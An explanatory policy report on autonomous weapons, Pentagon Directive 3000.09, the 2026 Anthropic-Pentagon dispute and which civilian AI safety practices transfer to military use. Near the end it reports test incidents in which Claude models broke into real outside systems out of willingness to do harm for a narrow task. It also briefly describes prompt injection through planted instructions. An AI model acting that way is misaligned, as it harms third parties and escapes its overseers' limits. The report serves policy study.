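# Civilian AI Safety Experience and Autonomous Weapons: What Transfers, and How Legislators Can Work with the Companies

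## Autonomous weapons, the companies that supply their AI, and the rules in force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides. Armed forces use both, and both increasingly run on machine learning. Older software followed rules written by engineers, while machine-learning software learns its behaviour from data. Some of this newer software comes from companies best known for chatbots or cloud storage.

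The United States intends to buy much more of it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to put the armed services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

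### Four systems on one range

The definition of an autonomous weapon above follows Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The definition is broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that the usual wording covers ordinary platforms that have existed for decades as well as futuristic ones.

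Missile-defence guns are among the older autonomous weapons. On a warship, a gun such as the Phalanx uses radar to find an incoming missile, checks its speed and course against set criteria, and fires. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can stop the gun, but nobody has time to pick the individual missile, so the gun is an autonomous weapon in the full sense. It causes little controversy because it shoots at objects, usually over open water, while a crew watches.

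A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the Russian Lancet and the Turkish Kargu among those in use, and the Lancet reportedly has AI-based targeting on board. Such a munition is autonomous if it, rather than the operator, chooses the target. As the Council on Foreign Relations explained in a commentary before the Directive's last revision, a munition is not an autonomous weapon if an operator marked one vehicle and it only waits for a good moment to strike. A munition sent to look for any tank in a valley is an autonomous weapon.

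Many products fall between those cases. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" modules, such as one from the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, which continue an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that one munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to how much control a human has over its use.

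In a drone swarm, many aircraft share data and divide the work among themselves, and a person commands the group as a whole. Under the Directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. So a swarm that attacks one designated column is semi-autonomous, while a swarm with orders to destroy armour across a district is autonomous, even if the drones and software are identical. Wood and colleagues point to two further problems with swarms: what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the others, and how hard it may be to reconstruct the swarm's "reasoning" afterwards.

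The last example is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which reads intelligence reports and ranks possible targets for an officer. Scale AI has demonstrated a roughly similar product, Defense Llama, for command, targeting and synthesizing reports. The officer decides, so this is decision support, but that does not by itself make it one of the safer examples. Wood and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli system (a scored database, not a language model) that rates people from their phone metadata, social connections and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. They worry that such tools let people hand over the moral burden of the choice, and that the way recommendations are displayed will incline officers to accept them. Automation bias is the researchers' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking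 it enough.

A system's place on this range shows who selects the target, but is a poor guide to how many civilians are in danger. An autonomous gun that fires at missiles over open sea can endanger fewer civilians than a non-autonomous system that lists names on an officer's screen.

### Who builds what

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly for civilian customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as uses of its model Claude. As of April 2026 there was no public evidence of a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. These developers also write usage policies, which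 limit what customers may do with the models. Two such limits led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out the computing power and storage that military software runs on. Google belongs in both groups.

Defence AI firms make military software, drones or AI-enabled weapons as their main business. Palantir sells platforms that merge satellite, radar and other data. It also sells a truck called Titan that supports targeting without a cloud connection. Shield AI's Hivemind software coordinates drones. Centaur, made by the German firm Helsing, has flown a Gripen fighter with a human supervisor on board in a mock air fight against a piloted one.

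Traditional arms makers now add AI to the missiles, ships and aircraft they build. Lockheed Martin makes an anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel from a group. Boeing is developing the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly as a wingman to human pilots.

*When algorithms go to war*, by PAX and Privacy International, describes technology giants and arms producers as two sectors that are merging. Both organisations campaign for binding rules and chose to profile the biggest companies, so their sample is not neutral, but the layering of suppliers they describe is real. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that Palantir's work on Maven, a Pentagon programme for intelligence and targeting, relied on Anthropic's models until some time before September 2026. One targeting product can thus combine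 a frontier developer's model, a defence firm's interface and a cloud company's servers, and a legislator who wants to know why it failed may have to question all three companies.

### Two technologies that fail differently

People call both the software in a munition and the software behind a chatbot "AI". They have little in common in use.

The munition usually carries a small vision model that takes in camera frames and outputs a location, a category such as "tank", and a confidence score. Engineers train it on labelled images, and it has to run on a cheap chip with no outside connection. Its characteristic failure is to misidentify an object when the surroundings differ from those in training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also describe a subtler case, in which the training images cover many climates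 but the field tests took place only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly tuning the model against those tests can make the weapon perform worse elsewhere, and nobody will notice until it is in use. An enemy can provoke such errors deliberately with decoys or camouflage.

The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose targeting algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals about nine and a quarter hours of film at 24 frames a second, or 3.7 hours at 60 frames a second, which they think may be too little for a weapon that will probably kill the people in the vehicle it hits. The comparison is a bit unfair to Hanwha, since well-chosen still images differ from one another far more than neighbouring frames of a film do. But it does show that the large number of frames a company advertises doesn't measure how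 reliable its weapon is.

A large language model works on text, usually in a data centre, and produces its answer a fragment at a time by predicting what should come next. It can invent a fact, leave out a caveat from the source report, or change its ranking when someone rewords the question. Because its answers are fluent and include reasons, an officer may find a wrong one persuasive, whereas someone watching a video feed may notice a wrong box around a tractor.

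Tests, remedies and expertise differ accordingly. A frontier developer may know more than anyone about how language models fail, yet have no special expertise in infrared seekers. Wood and colleagues urge people debating these weapons to name the system instead of saying "AI" wherever possible. This is a good rule for hearings, though it may be impractical in a statute.

### The law of armed conflict

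International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, with or without AI. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
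- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be a military one.

These duties fall on people, and no treaty lets a commander pass them to a machine. The practical question is whether a commander who launches the weapon can still carry them out. A vision model may help with distinction, which is partly a matter of perception, but recognising a rifle is much easier than recognising that the person holding it is trying to surrender. Proportionality is harder because it requires judging military advantage, which depends on the wider operation and which no sensor can detect. Precautions are difficult because checks made at launch can become outdated, for example if a school bus arrives twenty minutes later.

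Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also obliges its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but runs legal reviews under its own rules. The Directive requires Pentagon lawyers to complete a preliminary review before a weapon needing senior approval enters formal development, and another review before the armed forces field it. These reviews can establish that a weapon has lawful uses but cannot guarantee that each later use will be lawful, and a software update can change the weapon after the lawyers have examined it.

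### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Directive determines which autonomous weapons systems need extra scrutiny. According to an article in Lawfare, it neither bans nor permits any particular type, though many people think it bans them all. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many insiders believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while outside advocacy groups seemed to imagine that the Pentagon had a hidden stockpile of them.

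The extra scrutiny consists of two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for new input; that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets; and that testing covers realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment or targets can trigger a new review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need.

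The exemptions matter as much as the rule. For the four examples they work out as follows.

| System | Category in the Directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun on a crewed ship | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Exempt, as local defence against objects |
| Loitering munition | Semi-autonomous if an operator always selects the target; autonomous if any intended mode lets it choose | Only if autonomous |
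| Drone swarm on a strike mission | Semi-autonomous against a particular group that an operator selected; autonomous against a general class | Only if autonomous |
| Language model ranking targets | Outside the Directive, if it is not part of a weapon system | None |

The last row is in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a more modest update. A good deal of money depends on the outcome. Under a wider definition, products that contain a frontier developer's model could come under weapons review for the first time.

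The Directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive's glossary does not define this phrase. The Congressional Research Service reads it as broad involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used. A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The standard does not require a person to select each target (a human "in the loop") or even to watch and be able to intervene (a human "on the loop").

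One argument for keeping the standard vague is that the right amount of human involvement for shooting down missiles would be reckless for a strike in a city. But the vagueness also means that no outsider can show that a weapon has failed the standard. The rival phrase from the international debate, "meaningful human control", is hardly better. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls it overly vague and far too contentious.

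The Directive's testing rules have the same gap. They require rigorous testing of AI components, including operational testing, which means trials run by people independent of the maker under realistic conditions of use. But they don't set specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, and they require "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements without giving a number.

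The public also cannot easily see how the reviews go. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited congressional researchers who said in 2019 that they knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review, and a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems in January 2023. Congress has since used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, to require the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of changes to the Directive within 30 days and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. An amendment in the following year's act, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, concerns waivers and legal reviews.

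The Directive remains a department policy, which the executive can rewrite. A Senate text would put its review into statute, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's vote. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the Directive and required it to revisit the policy every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check whether a newer one has replaced it.

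### The gap in European law

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive civilian AI law, does not fill these gaps. Article 2 excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act still covers the civilian uses of a general-purpose model sold to the public. But Constantin points out that if a European developer refuses a military use and the customer objects, the developer can rely only on its contract, and no regulator under the Act can intervene.

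### Three tasks for a legislator

Much of the detail is still undecided, and companies are offering to supply it. Anyone who receives such an offer has to judge whether its safety methods transfer, because a test that works for a chatbot may be useless for the seeker that guides a weapon to its target. A technique or finding from civilian use transfers if it remains valid for weapons.

A technically sound proposal can still favour the company that wrote it, so judging the company's interests is a separate task. A frontier developer, a cloud company and a drone maker each gain from different definitions and exemptions.

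Legislators still have to decide how to organise their work with the companies: whom to hear from, what evidence to demand, who checks it, and how to use knowledge that only the companies have while keeping the decision with the legislature.

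## How company limits on weapons use became a question for legislators, 2024–2026

OpenAI banned armed forces from using its models until 2024. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker recalls that the ban was complete when she joined the company in 2021, and calls the policy that replaced it "light on specifics, to put it mildly". She led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its rules on military use, but her essay draws only on public reporting.

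Anthropic had meanwhile gone further into defence work than its rivals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best record of what followed, and neither side disputes the facts it sets out, with a few exceptions. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser terms than the commercial one. Those terms allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

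Both prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model already running on Pentagon systems.

The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won one of the Pentagon's four contracts with frontier developers.

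### The order to accept "any lawful use"

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. (Hegseth also uses the title Secretary of War, and many of the documents call the Pentagon the Department of War.) In a memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers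 to accept such terms, even for weapons development and battlefield operations.

According to the court record, the Pentagon demanded broader terms from Anthropic months before the January raid in which American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid therefore cannot have started the dispute, though it may well have made it worse. Some accounts do trace the dispute to the raid. The Congressional Research Service relayed reports that the military used Claude in the raid, that Anthropic asked how, and that the Pentagon demanded broader terms as a result. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that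 use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier for fear of sabotage or subversion, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

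### What Anthropic objected to

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His definition of fully autonomous weapons is close to the one in Directive 3000.09.

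Amodei still refused, for two reasons. He argued that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", so supplying them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also argued that without oversight, nobody can rely on these weapons to exercise the judgment that trained soldiers show every day, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted.

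Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance for a different reason, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where it is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. More capable models make this problem worse, whereas by his reasoning more reliable models would weaken the case against autonomous weapons.

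The two kinds of objection overlap a little. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". But in emails to the Pentagon, Amodei presented the proposed limits as technical judgments. He wrote that they came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

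A legislator can accept or reject an objection of principle without knowing anything about machine learning, but a claim about reliability has to be checked against a particular system at a particular time. Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to believe its claim about reliability because of what it had learned by building and testing Claude. How much weight the refusal deserves therefore depends on the value of that experience.

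Anthropic trains its models mainly for civilian customers and does not see how soldiers use them. Before a Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run their own evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. So Anthropic may well know how a language model fails in an office but know little about how it would fail in a targeting cell. However, the Pentagon argued about who had the authority to decide and did not produce test results showing that Claude was ready for such work.

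Amodei's statement contains no error rate, test result or threshold that a future model would have to pass, which makes the commitment hard to rely on. Shoker warns that what AI companies promise today may change tomorrow "based on criteria that are not self-evident". The statement also covers only frontier systems, so legislators can't use it to judge the small vision model in a loitering munition.

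### The designation, and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and went further, declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

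Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. It described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile party that might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

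Hours after the announcements of 27 February, OpenAI disclosed its own deal to supply models for classified military networks. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Scientific American wrote that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for full flexibility and hastily added surveillance limits only after Altman came under pressure.

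Those amendments concerned surveillance. OpenAI's published wording on weapons rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker thinks the word "direct" allows many other uses, and expects OpenAI to accept its models as part of an autonomous weapon as long as they do some other job. Her example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open-source models, apparently to turn spoken orders into digital commands. A company spokesperson said the work would have to comply with the usage policy. Whether it complies depends on whether one considers the model alone, which only converts speech, or the whole chain from the order to the strike.

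OpenAI had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" language. The public statements do not make clear which phrase would prevail if a lawful mission needed a language model to direct an autonomous weapon, so a legislator who wants to know would have to read the contract.

Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a note to Anthropic's staff. He heads a competitor that had just lost the business, and he later apologised for the note. Shoker's criticism carries more weight because it concerns the deal's wording, which anyone can check.

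### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted after Congress raised concerns about foreign technology in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
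| First decision | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that little remained of the government's security case. The government no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and Michael's memorandum had tied the loss of trust to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage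 or subvert a system. The statute requires the Pentagon to conclude that no milder measure would work, but the record did not show which ones it had considered.

Much of Lin's reasoning rests on the government's own conduct. The Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years and had praised the product. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. In April, officials were discussing joint work on the company's newer model, Mythos. This record makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon seriously feared sabotage. But Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not rule that Anthropic's limits were right or that the Pentagon had to accept them.

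The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises their April order, in which they weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, two of the three judges focused on the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

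Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Two judges cited it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude entirely, but their reasoning would apply to every large language model, including those that replaced Claude.

Katsas and Rao ruled against Anthropic in September. They held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk covered by the 2018 act (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They considered it the defence secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

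On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse notes that the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. This is suggestive, but the sample is small.

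For now, Anthropic has a judgment against the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but it remains excluded from Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the remaining restrictions cover the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon projects.

In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended at the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the classified work was about to follow. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir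 affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed this on American television and said the change had not hampered operations. Palantir runs the Maven platform from which the Pentagon removed Claude, so Sankar had an interest in describing the switch as painless. Still, if a customer can replace a supplier within about seven months, the supplier's refusal does little to limit what the customer does.

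### Who may set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the budget, but neither has similar power over the chief executive of an AI company. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes this case well. The institute's lawyer Joel Thayer grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

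Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself. But having to call a vendor even occasionally is a poor arrangement in a war, and a commander who used products from a dozen companies might have to keep track of a dozen usage policies.

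The company's case starts from a maker's ordinary freedom to refuse a use it thinks unsafe. A product may be unable to do a job even if the job is lawful. An engineering firm can decline to certify a part for loads it has never tested without claiming authority over its customer, and Anthropic says its position was similar. It did not object to any particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth himself said there were many to choose from.

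These two positions conflict less than both sides' rhetoric implied. A government can insist on deciding which uses are lawful, a company can decline to sell for some of them, and the government can then buy elsewhere. The dispute was over whether Anthropic could keep both the contract and the limits, and whether the government could punish it for refusing to give up either. The courts have dealt mainly with the punishment, and neither court was asked to decide whether a frontier model should be used in an autonomous weapon.

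Shoker also argues that Anthropic was asking for what is already American policy, the Directive's standard of appropriate human judgment. She suggests three possible explanations for the Pentagon's opposition. The two sides may have misunderstood each other, the Pentagon may have taken any refusal as an affront to its authority, or the two sides may really have disagreed about what appropriate judgment means.

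Shoker's comparison is close but not exact, because the Directive does not ban autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out that use of Claude for the time being. She also reads Amodei as open to future weapons with less human oversight than current policy demands. That reading seems too harsh, because his statement asks for proper oversight and guardrails, and current policy does not require a person to supervise each attack.

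Her argument about the word "lawful" is stronger. Governments have stretched the law before, and she cites the Bush administration's memos on torture and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its count of drone strike deaths. The United States also has few statutes on autonomous weapons, and the main rules are in a directive that the Pentagon writes, interprets and can revise. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" is therefore largely agreeing to whatever the executive permits, within the general limits of the law of armed conflict.

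The Congressional Research Service noted in March that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. Congress could write the Directive's requirements into law, require the Pentagon to notify it when it uses AI models in certain ways, or withhold money for uses it considers too risky. Members introduced several bills along these lines in 2026.

To write these limits well, legislators need engineers who will say in public that a system is not ready, and the dispute has made speaking out riskier. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. Both groups have interests of their own, but the worry is reasonable,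 because other suppliers will have seen that the Washington ruling leaves in place a penalty that followed a public disagreement about safety.

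## Which civilian safety practices carry over to weapons

Anthropic based its refusal on what it had learned from building and testing Claude, mostly for civilian customers. Other frontier developers have similar experience and broadly similar safety practices. Each practice works because of certain conditions in civilian use, and some of those conditions disappear when the customer is an army. Five questions help to find out which:

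- Is the hazard the same? A chatbot's developer worries that the model will help someone do harm, or will act against its user's wishes. A weapon does harm by design, and the danger is that it harms the wrong people.
- Is the operating environment known? Office software will meet much the same documents next month as this month, but a munition may meet terrain and vehicles that its training data lacked.
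- Is there an adversary who adapts to the system? People try to trick chatbots too, but few of them have the resources of an enemy state.
- Does evidence of failure come back? Conversations with a public chatbot pass through the developer's servers. A munition usually destroys itself along with any record it kept.
- Can someone withdraw or correct the system? A developer can replace a model on its own servers quickly. Nobody can recall a loitering munition that has lost its link.

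A civilian safety practice carries over to weapons if the conditions it depends on still hold. If they no longer hold but the armed forces could restore them, the practice needs rebuilding. If nobody can restore them, the practice fails. The table treats a language model that suggests targets to an officer separately from a vision model inside a munition, because the results differ between them.

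| Practice | Language model on a classified network | Vision model in a munition |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Carries over | Carries over, but the enemy may capture the device |
| Adversarial testing | Carries over | Method carries over, with different attacks and testers |
| Capability evaluation | Needs rebuilding around the military task | Needs rebuilding around targets and terrain |
| Published model reports | Need rebuilding for readers with clearance | Need rebuilding for readers with clearance |
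| Staged release | Needs rebuilding | Needs rebuilding, with no recall after launch |
| Incident reporting | Needs rebuilding | Needs rebuilding, often without a log |
| Monitoring of use | Fails for the developer; the armed forces can rebuild it | Fails once the link is gone |
| Usage policy | Fails as a control on use | Fails as a control on use |
| Alignment training | Fails as a guarantee | Hardly applies |

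### Security and adversarial testing

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers therefore limit who can access the weights and guard them against theft and tampering. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block a dangerous action outright. Armies face the same hazard, since foreign intelligence services want to steal or sabotage both civilian and military models.

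Military use adds some problems. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy can recover its model and practise attacking it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also warns that military models differ little from commercial ones, and that weak points in the supply chain could let someone alter a model's data or parameters. Someone who corrupted an office assistant's training data might therefore also corrupt a targeting tool.

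In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, a developer pays people to find ways to make its model misbehave, so that it can fix them before criminals find them. Testers disguise forbidden requests or hide instructions in a document the model will read, and the developer then retrains the model or adds filters. This practice carries over well to weapons because it is already designed to counter an opponent. An enemy who knows that a language model reads intercepted messages can plant instructions in them, and a tester who has spent years hiding instructions in web pages will know how to check whether the model follows them.

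Testing a munition takes different testers from testing a chatbot, because an enemy will try to fool it with paint, nets, heaters and plywood tanks, and skill at tricking chatbots is not much help with those. Weapons testers also have fewer real attacks to learn from. People attack public chatbots every day where the developer can see it, which keeps adding to the list of known tricks, but a foreign army can keep its best trick secret until a war starts. Finding no failures in peacetime tests is therefore weaker evidence that a system is hard to fool when the system is a weapon than when it is a chatbot.

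Developers have also learned that this kind of testing can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A military test range faces the same danger with higher stakes, because an AI that believes it is in an exercise may be connected to live systems.

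### Practices that need rebuilding

A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a network. The developer sets thresholds in advance, and a model that crosses one should trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. For example, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August, after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

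A weapons buyer is paying for dangerous capability, but is unsure whether the weapon will hit the right targets, in which places, and despite which deceptions. The civilian practice of setting a threshold before the test is still worth copying, because it stops people from deciding afterwards that the result was good enough.

The threshold also has to be measurable. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as the point at which automated AI research may become a risk. In August it judged, with reduced confidence, that this had not happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the same question with extensive access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.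 Since well-informed specialists can disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a statute needs one that is easier to measure.

Outsiders can have such disagreements only because companies publish model reports. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and a new edition appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed some embarrassing episodes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them.

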